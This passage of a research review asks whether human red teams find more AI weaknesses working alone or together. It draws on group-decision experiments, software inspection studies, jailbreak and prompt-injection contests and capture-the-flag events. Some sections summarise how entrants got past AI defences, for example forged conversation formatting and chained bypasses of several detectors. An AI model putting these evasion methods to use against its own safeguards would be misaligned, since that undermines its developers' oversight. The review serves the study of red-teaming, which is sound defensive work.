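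The strongest predictor of a group advantage was whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words and poorly at moral dilemmas, and they tended to do worse when people couldn't be sure whether a solution would work. Difficulty was a less reliable predictor. Harder versions of the room task again favoured groups over the average individual, but harder versions of a whack-a-mole game favoured individuals. The researchers relied on people's ratings of each task and did not vary one feature at a time, so some other feature of the tasks may partly explain the apparent effect of having a provable answer.

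Groups also had an advantage on some creative tasks. When asked to think of ways to categorise foods, groups had 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a nominal group. This seems to conflict with the brainstorming research, but that research compared groups with everybody's pooled ideas, which are much harder to beat. Three or six people working separately could easily produce more than 1.6 times as many different ideas as the best of them.

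### Finding more or getting more right

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) used a more realistic task. Teams of one to 32 people had an hour to go through 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. The researchers merged all the teams' reports and removed duplicates and errors, which left 49 real events. They measured each team's recall, the share of those events it found, and its precision, the share of its reports that were correct.

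The researchers formed nominal groups by pooling reports from random sets of people, drawn from eighteen who had worked alone. These groups consistently had higher recall than real teams with a similar amount of labour. But pooling also combined everyone's mistakes, so precision fell as the groups grew. People in real teams could see and correct each other's reports.

Mao and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Nominal groups generally scored higher than small teams, but teams of 16 or more beat nominal groups of that size by 0.54 to 0.35. However, a list can score well and still miss many events. A list that has 60% of the events but is right only 30% of the time scores 0.40, while one that has 40% of the events and is right 80% of the time scores 0.53, even though it misses more.

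Precision matters to a relief agency because a mistake can send trucks to the wrong village. For a red team, the importance of precision depends on how long it takes to test a plan. If testers can run a plan in a few minutes, a failed one wastes little time, while a plan they never thought of could leave a safeguard untested. Recall then matters more, which favours pooling. If every plan needs a week of engineering before anyone can try it, false leads waste far more time, and a team's ability to weed them out matters more.

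Individuals in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, although their pay depended partly on their own activity. They also spent less of their time classifying events, which takes thought, and more filtering out irrelevant tweets, which can take a single click. The largest teams still did better on the combined score.

There were only four teams of 16 and four of 32, though, and the large nominal groups all drew on the same 18 people. Nobody corrected the nominal groups' pooled lists. An editor might have removed many of a list's errors in an hour, without any teamwork during the search.

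### When only one person knows

All of this assumes that group members tell each other what they know, and often they don't. Suppose three testers are choosing between plans A and B. All three know the same four arguments for B and one argument for A, and each knows two more arguments for A that the others have not heard. Each tester therefore knows four arguments for B and three for A, and prefers B. If they shared everything, they would all know seven arguments for A and four for B.

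Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The example is adapted from Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. The strongest candidate had eight good points, and each rival had four. When every student read all the information, groups chose the strongest candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

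In other groups, each student read only two of the strongest candidate's eight good points, although the four students had all eight between them. They could have pooled what they had read, but they tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Tests of what members remembered suggested that talking had preserved their distorted impressions.

Facts that more members know are more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to remember and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes facts against that option even less likely to come up.

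Groups can neglect the facts that matter most. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They talked more about facts that everybody knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Communicating by computer instead of face to face made no difference, even though typing may spare members from waiting to speak.

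These experiments don't show that people would do better working alone. In the example with two plans, three testers who voted without meeting would also choose plan B. They would find the better plan only if somebody collected their notes as well as their votes. A red team that asks each tester only for a favourite plan would lose the same information that groups tend to miss in meetings.

How much shared information bias affects a red team probably depends on how the team judges plans. Citing earlier research, University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias* describes the bias as strongest on ambiguous tasks, where the group is trying to agree rather than find a correct solution. Pressure to finish also makes it worse. A team that ranks untested plans under time pressure faces both problems. Being able to run the plans makes a team safer, but only if the person with the unusual plan mentions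 it.

Testers may also do better if they know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups that included people who already knew each other were the most likely to choose the right suspect when some members had clues that nobody else had, but groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. A permanent red team may therefore have an advantage over a newly formed one, at least when its members know different things.

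### Looking for flaws in software

In software inspection, the closer analogy mentioned earlier, people typically read a document or program alone first and then meet to compile a list of defects. The team can find new defects during the meeting, but it can also leave out defects that an inspector had found alone.

In *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, Votta (1993) found that inspectors discovered only about 4% of the defects in the meeting itself. They had found almost all the others while reading alone. Scheduling the meetings also delayed the work, so Votta suggested that most inspections could do without a full meeting.

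*Assessing Software Review Meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) compared two independent experiments. Reviewers who met did not find significantly more defects than reviewers who worked without meeting, but meetings helped filter out false alarms. Similarly, in the typhoon experiment, real teams found fewer events than pooled individuals but also made fewer mistakes.

Hidden-profile research suggests why the 31 inspection teams described earlier tended to leave out defects that few members had spotted. If only one inspector has noticed something, nobody else can bring it up or back it up, and the inspector may decide it was a mistake. This process removes false alarms, but it can also remove real defects that few members noticed.

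Inspection teams also find more when their members look in different ways. In *Investigating the Defect Detection Effectiveness and Cost Benefit of Nominal Inspection Teams*, Biffl and Halling (2003) used experimental data and a probability model to study teams whose members never talk. Some inspectors used a checklist, while others read the document from a particular point of view, such as a user's. Teams that mixed these techniques found considerably more defects than teams in which everyone used the single best one. Telling testers to start from different places may therefore protect variety that would be lost if they were only kept apart.

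Edmundson and colleagues (2013) came even closer to red teaming in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. They hired 30 developers to search a small web application's code for security vulnerabilities. No developer found all the known vulnerabilities, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate, so relying on one trusted expert would have been a mistake. Pooling several reviews is the obvious remedy, but developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so somebody would have to check the pooled list.

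### Weaknesses and chains

The puzzle experiments favour groups and the inspection experiments mostly favour pooling, but the results are compatible because the tasks differ. An inspector who spots a defect on page three of a document usually doesn't need to know about another on page nine, so talking adds little to the search. In letters-to-numbers, each deduction builds on earlier ones and a mistake can waste several trials, so it helps to have someone else checking.

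To devise an escape plan, testers have to find individual weaknesses, which is like inspection, and may then have to combine several into a working sequence, which is more like the puzzle. The evidence favours testers working apart when they look for weaknesses, and talking when they combine them and check the result.

Pooling also greatly increases the number of possible combinations. Suppose three testers each find four weaknesses, with no overlap. Each tester can make six pairs from their own list, so the three lists yield 18 pairs when kept separate. The pooled list of 12 weaknesses yields 66. The additional 48 pairs combine weaknesses found by different people, so no tester could have considered them using only their own list. Most of these pairs probably won't be useful.

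A shared document is enough to show testers which of their separately found weaknesses might combine into one plan. Discussion helps more when they have to work out whether one weakness really leads to the other, because each tester understands only half of the plan. If they also use the discussion to decide which weaknesses to keep on the list, they risk dropping the ones that only one person found.

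## What do public jailbreak competitions show?

Unlike the laboratory experiments described so far, public jailbreak competitions involve attacking AI systems. Hundreds or thousands of people try to make real models misbehave, and some organisers publish every attempt. The results show fairly clearly that a crowd can get past defences that stop its strongest members. They show much less about teamwork, because organisers seldom report who worked with whom.

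Most of these contests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to change what the model does. These attacks are usually short, whereas an AI system's escape plan might have many steps. The contests therefore resemble the search for single weaknesses more than the work of combining them.

### Who enters, and with whom?

HackAPrompt, an early contest held in 2023, set ten challenges in which entrants had to make a model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) reports that entrants solved nine of the ten within a few days.

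In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, teams first wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets behind one another's defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers got past every defence at least once.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of the same name in which entrants wrote emails meant to trick an AI email assistant into sending a message its user had not asked for. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and the organisers strengthened the defences for the second.

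Two later contests also used prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran one to test whether published defences would hold up against human attackers. The other, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. In that contest, an attack usually counted only if the AI system's final reply also gave the user no sign of it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

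| Contest | Entrants | Team size |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | More than 2,800 people | Up to four |
| SaTML | 163 registered teams, of which 65 attacked | Not reported |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 people in 292 teams | 2.1 on average |
| LLMail-Inject, second phase | 218 new people in 110 new teams | 2.0 on average |
| Contest run by Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 people | Results count individuals |
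| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 people | Results count individuals |

The average team sizes in LLMail-Inject could come from very different mixes of teams. In the first phase, nearly every team might have been a pair, but 200 people working alone and 92 teams of four or five would give the same average. Only the second mix would be much use for comparing individuals with teams.

The SaTML figures give a rough idea of how much teammates worked together. Debenedetti and colleagues count 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence it attacked and 1,800 pairings of a person with a defence, so on average about one and a half members of a team worked on each defence it attacked. Many of the "teams" were probably one person, or a few people who divided the defences among themselves.

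Some of the leading entrants in HackAPrompt cooperated more closely. They built tools for sharing prompts within their team, testing prompts in bulk and partly automating how they shortened them. The bulk testing or the shortening could have helped them win just as much as the sharing. No one can check whether weaker teams shared prompts too, because about 560,000 of the contest's 600,000 prompts come from a practice page that didn't record who wrote them.

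The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge was larger still, with 1.8 million attempts and about 60,000 successes, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues. Its organisers have not released the data, so outsiders can't compare solo and team entries.

### What does a crowd find that its best member misses?

Nasr and colleagues provide the clearest figures on pooling. They compared the people in their contest with an automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. In the search, one AI model kept rewriting attacks and another scored them.

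| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person among those who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The best person therefore failed in about seven scenarios that somebody else broke. A developer who hired only that person would have thought those seven were safe.

The crowd could have succeeded without its members talking to each other. By the pooling formula, even if an attack occurs to only one person in a hundred, at least one of a few hundred people working separately would probably find it.

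The 75% is also an unreliable measure of what one person can do. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and two of them did worse than the automated search. Stronger attackers may have skipped a few scenarios, which would have excluded them from the comparison. Nasr and colleagues warn that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each. The best person may have failed in some of the seven scenarios because they gave up early.

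The search result has the opposite problem, because the search had only one run of up to 800 attempts per scenario, while hundreds of people might try the same scenario. Results varied a lot from run to run, so Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have done significantly better. Comparing a crowd with a single run, rather than with several pooled runs, is the same mistake as comparing a team with one individual. The six-point gap between the best person and the search is also only about two scenarios. And AI models have improved so much since 2025 that we can infer little from the 69% about what an automated attacker could do now.

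Someone choosing between two testers and ten needs to know how many people broke each of the seven scenarios that the best person missed, which the whole crowd's 100% result doesn't reveal. If a third of the entrants could break a given scenario, four testers working separately would have an 80% chance of breaking it, compared with 1% if only one entrant in 400 could.

The SaTML contest suggests that breaking a typical defence doesn't take many teams. On average, 27 teams attacked each of the 44 defences, and 14 of them broke it. If every team had a 50% chance of breaking a defence, four teams working separately would all fail only 6% of the time. But some defences were much harder to break than others, and a larger pool of teams would help with those.

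### Do a few people account for most of the success?

Entrants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 users, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

The leading attackers seem to have been far more persistent than the rest, but not obviously more skilled per attempt. If the 50 people who made the most attempts also had the most successes, they averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while everybody else averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. Both groups would then have succeeded on about 3% of their attempts.

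That doesn't rule out a difference in skill. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant, so leaders who chose harder targets would look less skilled than they were. The totals also count rewordings of one trick as separate successes. A better test of skill is whether someone found an attack that works in many situations.

Dziemian and colleagues looked for such attacks by grouping successful ones with very similar text. Five groups worked in at least three scenarios.

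| Attacks in the group | Scenarios (of 41) | Models (of 13) | People who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four of the five groups of attacks each came from a single person. One of those people wrote all 63 versions of an attack that worked in about half of the scenarios. The fifth group came from several people. It worked in the fewest scenarios, but on as many models as the most successful group.

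This result supports working alone, but the method exaggerates it. One person's rewordings of an attack naturally resemble each other. If a second person worded the same idea differently, that attack could fall outside the group, and the idea would still appear to have a single inventor. Five groups of attacks are also too few to conclude that rare ideas generally work more widely than common ones.

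A single entrant does seem able to supply an attack with unusually wide reach. In a public contest, that person can submit it without first getting colleagues to take it seriously, as they would have to in a meeting. The inspection and hidden-profile experiments suggest that teams often drop what only one member has noticed.

Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 also had few winners. By the company's own account, 339 people took part and four entries won. A red team of ten, drawn at random from those 339 people, would have had only about an 11% chance of including any of the four winners. Many of the other entrants may still have partly succeeded.

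A tester could collect hundreds of successful attacks on weak models without getting any closer to beating a strong one, so counting successes can hide how much the rare ones matter. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on every model in the contest. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the toughest model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

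### Why do separate entrants have similar ideas?

Two of the contests, SaTML and LLMail-Inject, gave teams a good reason to keep their methods secret, because sharing them would have lost points. Each additional team that broke a defence reduced its value by 15% for every team that had already broken it. Once ten teams had succeeded, the defence was worth only a fifth of its original value. Early solvers also earned more than late ones.

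Even so, separate teams often had similar ideas. SaTML entrants tended to assume that other teams would build defences like their own, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that they were right. All three winning defences planted decoy secrets. In LLMail-Inject, all three first-phase teams that described their methods relied on forged conversation formatting. Several HackAPrompt teams discovered the same very short attack, according to Schulhoff and colleagues.

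The wording of attacks was also repetitive. The 137,063 chats in the SaTML data have only 6,402 different openings (the first 20 characters), and the 5,461 successful chats have just 408. Much of this repetition is probably within teams, since a team that finds a promising template will try many versions of it. Even so, counting attacks can greatly overstate their variety.

The teams' attacks may have overlapped because the teams had read the same material, or because one team copied another despite the scoring. The target may also have had one weakness so obvious that everyone found it, in which case the overlap reflects the model more than the attackers. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

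It is plausible that attackers devise similar attacks because they read the same material. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed people who attack language models and found that even those who work alone borrow from shared forums. HackAPrompt's organisers held office hours in an online community with more than 20,000 members. One team in the second phase of LLMail-Inject joined with six days to go and drew its ideas largely from published research. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that some of their entrants arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same techniques.

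A "solo" attacker may therefore have had a lot of help, which matters for any comparison with teams. Someone who regularly reads a forum gets many of the benefits of an interacting group, along with the risk of fixating on other people's ideas. Such help also means that a pool of solo attackers contains fewer independent thinkers than it appears to, as in the earlier experiment with Google.

AI tools make it even harder to separate individuals from groups. One of the leading LLMail-Inject teams used a language model to write new versions of an email that had already worked, and the team reported that one in every 10 to 15 versions succeeded. One person with such a tool can submit as many attacks as a sizeable team, though most would be variations of the same attack.

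Competing teams may also have learned from each other during the contests. In HackAPrompt, one team discovered a new type of attack that made it easier to beat ChatGPT, the model worth double points. Schulhoff and colleagues report that scores on the public leaderboard then rose significantly and that prompts suddenly became much longer. The longer prompts are consistent with many people using the new method, but it is unknown whether rivals heard about it or worked it out for themselves.

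LLMail-Inject's organisers tried to force entrants to devise new attacks. For the second phase, they had an AI model reword the attacks that had succeeded in the first, then blocked any submission that was too similar. They also removed certain formatting from emails, which should have weakened the type of attack that the first-phase leaders had favoured. Yet both second-phase teams that described their methods still used variants of it.

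The attacks did change in some ways. A text filter from the first phase caught 60% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the forbidden action, but only 43% of the second-phase ones. Another detector's catch rate rose from 76% to 90%, so the new attacks weren't harder for every detector to catch. The organisers also changed several defences at once, and Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The blocklist may have led people to new ideas or to new wording for old ones.

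### Why can't the contests isolate the effect of teamwork?

People choose their own teammates. Strong attackers may team up with each other, and colleagues at a security company can easily enter together. Several of the people behind prize-winning attacks in LLMail-Inject list Trend Micro as their employer. If a team like that beats most solo entrants, its members might have beaten them separately too. Self-selection could also make teams look weaker, if beginners join teams for support while experts enter alone to keep the whole prize.

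Leaderboards also compare a team of four with one person instead of with the pooled results of four people working alone. Teams could therefore fill the whole top ten even if teamwork made each member less effective.

Differences in hours worked also make it hard to compare teams with individuals. A team of four can work in shifts, or it can have only one active member. Counting attempts doesn't solve this, because some entrants use scripts, and one person with a script can easily make more attempts than four people typing.

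The prizes affect what entrants look for. HackAPrompt took points off for long prompts, and prompts got shorter towards the deadline as entrants trimmed what they already had. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. An entrant with a working attack may therefore earn more by shortening it than by finding a different kind of attack. A red team asked to find every kind of attack would spend that time looking for others.

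LLMail-Inject also rewarded speed. A team that solved a level late could earn as little as three quarters of what the first team earned. Teams therefore had a reason to try the most obvious attack immediately, and a group that talked things over first might lose points even if it ended up with a better plan.

SaTML's rules may have favoured discussion. Teams could practise as much as they liked against each defence, but in the scored round they started with 1,050 points and lost 50 for every chat, so a team that needed 21 chats scored nothing beyond a possible bonus for being early. The scored round therefore rewarded using few attempts, as did the letters-to-numbers puzzle, on which groups of three did so well. If teamwork helps attackers anywhere, it may well be in a contest like this one, and the benefit would not show up in a contest that allowed unlimited attempts without penalty.

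Most of the contests also set fairly small tasks. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena allowed one attack in one place, with no chance to respond to what the model did next. LLMail-Inject came closer to requiring a plan with several steps, because an email had to reach the assistant, avoid detection, trigger the forbidden action and get the action's details right. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions met all four conditions.

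The steps also interfered with each other. About 19% of the emails that the defences caught triggered the action, compared with only 4% of those that evaded them. Attacks strong enough to influence the model tended to be easy to detect, so it wasn't enough to perfect each step separately.

One winning team reported finding a different way around each of four defences and then combining them to get past all four at once. If four strangers had each found one of those methods, pooling their finished attacks would not have solved the hardest levels, even though the pool contained all the parts. Lorge and Solomon described this kind of gain from combining partial plans. But one patient person could have done all the work, and the team's account doesn't show how its members divided it.

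### What could the LLMail-Inject data still show?

Abdelnabi and colleagues released all 461,640 submissions, each with a team number, the time, the level the team was attacking and the steps that succeeded. Researchers can use these records to answer some questions about pooling.

A researcher could draw random sets of two, five or 20 teams and count how many of the 40 first-phase levels each set solved. This would show how quickly the number of solved levels rises as teams are added, which the single figure of 100% from Nasr and colleagues can't show. If five teams solved nearly as many levels as 50, a developer would have little reason to pay for the larger group.

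The same data could help to separate the effect of more people from the effect of more attempts. For a given level, the researcher could compare 1,000 attempts by one team with 100 attempts by each of ten teams. If the ten teams succeeded more often, different people were probably bringing different ideas. The comparison would need to focus on levels with many attempts, because teams that eventually beat the toughest individual detector needed about 500 attempts on average before their first success, and the number varied enormously between teams.

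The times of the attempts could be used to check whether attackers get stuck. If a break helps contestants as it helped fixated participants in the laboratory, a team's first attempts after a day away should belong to a new family more often than attempts from the middle of a long session. This would be only weak evidence that the break itself helped, since people may take a break because they have run out of ideas, or come back because they have had a new one.

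Measuring variety would take more work, because the released labels only sort attacks into direct instructions, obfuscation and social engineering. Abdelnabi and colleagues also list 12 finer families but did not assign individual submissions to them. Automatic grouping by wording doesn't settle the question either. One method found 198 clusters but left 92,615 of the 208,095 distinct prompts ungrouped. The ungrouped prompts could be original ideas or just unusual phrasings of familiar ones, so someone would have to read a good sample.

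The data can't show whether teams do better than individuals, because the records identify teams without giving their members or size. Overlapping bursts of submissions could come from several people or from one person running a script in the background.

The organisers presumably know how many people registered for each team, since they reported both totals. If they released the team sizes, a researcher could pool random sets of solo entrants and compare them with real teams of the same size. Matching the pooled sets and teams on their results from the first few days would help. The teams would still be self-selected, though, and their members might have differed from solo entrants in skill or free time in ways that early results don't capture.

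The SaTML data might be a better place to start. Its records include both user and team identifiers, so a researcher could separate teams with one active account from teams with several. With only 65 attacking teams, the comparison could detect only a large difference. The researcher would also misclassify people who shared one account as a solo attacker.

A new contest could avoid self-selection. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena regularly. For one round, the organisers could ask solo entrants to accept random assignment to either a team of four or a nominal group of four people who never meet, and pay each group according to how many attack families its members find between them. If all 464 original participants had agreed, there would have been 58 teams and 58 nominal groups. That is less than half the number needed to detect even a large effect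 on a single attack, but scoring every group on dozens of scenarios would partly make up for the shortfall.

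## How do capture-the-flag teams divide the work, and does it pay?

Capture-the-flag contests are a good place to see what attackers gain by dividing the work, because most are team events and their puzzles fall into recognised specialties. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021) is a survey of these contests for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. More than 87% of the 879 contests in its data used the "Jeopardy" format, in which organisers publish separate puzzles and teams solve them in almost any order. Solving a puzzle reveals a hidden string of text (the flag), which the team submits for points. A computer checks the flag, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

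In the SaTML contest, every target was a model set up to protect a secret. A Jeopardy contest, by contrast, mixes several kinds of puzzle, usually cryptography, web security, forensics (recovering hidden data from files), reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and binary exploitation (taking advantage of a flaw in a program). The puzzles rarely depend on one another, so each member can take a different kind. Janse van Rensburg and Baker note that teammates may hardly interact during a contest.

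### How the best picoCTF teams worked

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a free online contest that anyone can enter, though only American school students can win prizes. The 2019 contest lasted two weeks and had 124 puzzles in six categories. Of the 18,201 teams that solved at least one puzzle, 13 solved them all. In *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) describe group interviews with 17 of the 25 members of the top five teams.

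| Place | Had members worked together before? | Leadership | Division of the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Some | Informal | Specialists, each with a second specialty |
| 2nd | No | Shared | Specialists, each with a second specialty |
| 3rd | No | Shared | Specialists who knew the basics of every category |
| 4th | Some | A captain | Specialists and one generalist |
| 5th | Some | Informal | A mix of specialists and generalists |

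All five teams recruited people by specialty and put each person in charge of a category. Members said this stopped two people from working on the same puzzle without realising it. It also let the person who understood a puzzle best decide what help to ask for. A cryptography specialist might ask a teammate to research a cipher, while a web specialist might ask somebody else to search the same code for flaws.

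A specialist who got stuck usually went first to the teammate whose second specialty was that category, and then to everybody else. Asking for help didn't work when the specialist was stuck on something nobody else understood. One team had no specialist in reverse engineering, so its members worked on those puzzles together, suggesting ideas and checking each other's work.

Two of the top three teams consisted of people who had never worked together, which is surprising because in the criminal-case experiment described earlier, groups whose members knew each other did best when the clues were scattered among them. But a picoCTF puzzle comes with everything needed to solve it, so a player doesn't depend on a stranger to mention a missing clue. The teams complained mainly that it was hard to see who was working on what and that their notes got lost in long chat histories.

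These interviews can't show that specialising caused the teams to win. Cuevas and colleagues spoke only to the top teams, and the team in 5,000th place may have divided its puzzles the same way. The top five and eight other teams solved every puzzle, so only speed determined their ranking. Ranking by speed particularly rewards teams that work on many puzzles at once.

### Why do larger teams score more?

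Solo players and teams often compete on the same puzzles. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, many contests accept teams of one. Where organisers limited team size, the limit was never above ten and was usually below five, and some major contests had no limit. Scores should therefore be easy to compare across team sizes, but nobody appears to have published a comparison. The public records behind ENISA's statistics list each contest's format, dates, difficulty and puzzles, but not the teams' sizes or scores.

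The picoCTF figures suggest that large teams do well. More than 90,000 people competed in 46,052 registered teams, an average of about two per team, while the top five teams averaged five members. However, a larger team should score more even if its members never share ideas.

One reason is time. Suppose a contest's puzzles take 60 hours to solve and each player has 15 hours. Four players who split the puzzles finish them all, but four who work separately might all start with the easiest ones and solve the same quarter. The team then beats the nominal group by a wide margin, the opposite of the usual brainstorming result. But this advantage comes only from dividing the list. If an organiser had given each solo player a different quarter, they would also have finished everything, without speaking to each other.

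Skills have a similar effect. Suppose a contest has four specialties with ten puzzles in each, and every player can solve all ten in their own specialty and the three easiest in each of the others. With enough time, one player solves 19 of the 40 puzzles, while four players with different specialties solve all 40. Four players drawn at random will usually share some specialties, so their pooled results cover about 31 puzzles on average (if the specialties are equally common). The team with four different specialties therefore solves 21 more puzzles than a lone player, even without any discussion. About 12 of those come from having more people and nine from recruiting people with different skills.

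Self-selection also confounds this comparison, as it did in the jailbreak competitions. The picoCTF teams judged potential members by their results in earlier contests, and one team looked for people who wanted to finish near the top. Their members were therefore probably more skilled than most entrants and may have put in more hours.

Some organisers already choose the teams, which would help with this problem. At an event called Cambridge2Cambridge, people qualified individually, and the organisers used their scores to build teams of equal skill. If they also picked some qualifiers at random to compete alone, they could compare teams with nominal groups, as in the experiment proposed for jailbreak contests. Ideally, they would run one version in which solo players choose their own puzzles and another in which each gets a share of the list. The difference between the nominal groups' scores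 in the two versions would measure how much a team gains by avoiding duplicate work. Any lead that teams still had over the nominal groups in the second version would have to come from working together.

Scores can also help a team assign roles. In *Capture the Flag for Team Construction in Cybersecurity*, Chang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) had ten students play a short contest individually, then used their scores in each skill to form balanced teams and give everyone a role in a class project. An algorithm chose the roles that gave each team the highest total score, so a student might not be assigned their best subject. For example, if one student scores 90 in web security and 80 in cryptography, and a teammate scores 70 and 20, the first should take cryptography because the team's total is then 150 rather than 110. The students said the exercise helped them learn what their teammates were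 good at. But Chang and colleagues compared the class only with the previous year's seven students, who had no contest, so the experiment can't show whether teams with assigned roles solve more puzzles than people working alone.

### Do better teams talk less?

Researchers have measured teamwork more directly in contests where students defend a computer network. At the Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, each team takes over a fictional company's network and keeps it running while a red team attacks it. The students must also write reports on the attacks and complete urgent office tasks.

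In 2016, students wore badges that detected when they were face to face with a teammate. The US Army Research Laboratory's announcement, *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018), says that teams with less face-to-face contact were usually more successful. Norbou Buchler, who led the laboratory's team, said that good teams "already know what to do" and don't need to discuss every detail.

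*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018), a follow-up study of the 2017 contest, describes the 2016 results more fully. Teams with less face-to-face contact did better at keeping services running and reporting attacks. But teams with more contact did better at the urgent tasks, which needed quick coordination, so the announcement's title is too sweeping.

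Even where teams with less contact scored higher, the lower contact may not have been the cause, since a team has more to talk about when its website has just gone down. The badges also missed anything the students typed to each other.

In the 2017 study, researchers asked eight teams of eight students about their skills and experience. Teams whose members filled more roles were better at keeping services running, which the researchers took as support for role specialisation. But the number of roles mainly measures how many skills a team has, not whether members stuck to their own jobs, and the researchers themselves describe the best teams as having "multiple overlapping roles". Teams with fewer roles were better at reporting attacks, although the analysis left about a 10% chance that this effect was zero or ran the other way.

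The effects of roles, experience and collaboration are hard to separate with only eight teams, especially since the more experienced teams tended to have more roles. None of the three clearly predicted how well a team resisted the red team, the score closest to our subject.

These students were also defending. They had to keep ten services running while handling a stream of other jobs, so it made sense for each of them to work on their own part. Attackers may need only one way in, and a red team inventing an escape plan has no routine to follow. The defence contests are therefore weak evidence about whether attackers should talk less.

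### Where do AI agents stand?

AI agents now compete in many of these contests, which makes recent results much harder to use as evidence about human teams. Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two contests in March 2025 and reported the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Agents did very well in the first, which had only cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles solvable without connecting to other machines. They did worse in the second, where about two thirds of the puzzles required such connections.

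*STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that by November 2025 an AI system had beaten human teams in a live four-hour contest at Florida State University, by only ten points. That same month, the training company Hack The Box gave human teams and teams using AI the same 36 puzzles. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, but only a human team solved all 36.

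In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the 17 new puzzles from a 24-hour university contest. The best agent cost about $96 to run.

| Contest | Best AI result |
|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 19 of 20 puzzles, 20th of 403 registered teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 20 of 62 puzzles, 859th of 8,129 registered teams |
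| Florida State University, November 2025 | 1st, with 215 points to the best human team's 205 |
| Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 32 of 36 puzzles, against 36 for the best human team |
| University contest studied by Tang and colleagues | Enough points for 2nd place |

These results already understate what AI can do. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute had built.

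Many leading human teams now use AI agents as well. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest had one. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle that year, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The puzzles and entrants also changed, so the increase can't be attributed to AI alone or treated as a sign of better teamwork. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that the top team at another contest, Insomni'hack, used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. The other three involved an enormous file that organisers handed out in person, a video game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers face to face. Older records, such as those from picoCTF 2019, are a better source for learning how human teams work.

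For a beginners' contest, Macaulay and colleagues built an agent that started a separate solver for each puzzle, and it solved 20 of them in under ten minutes. The agent took the picoCTF teams' way of dividing work to its limit. Its result shows how far an attacker can get on separate puzzles just by working on all of them at once.

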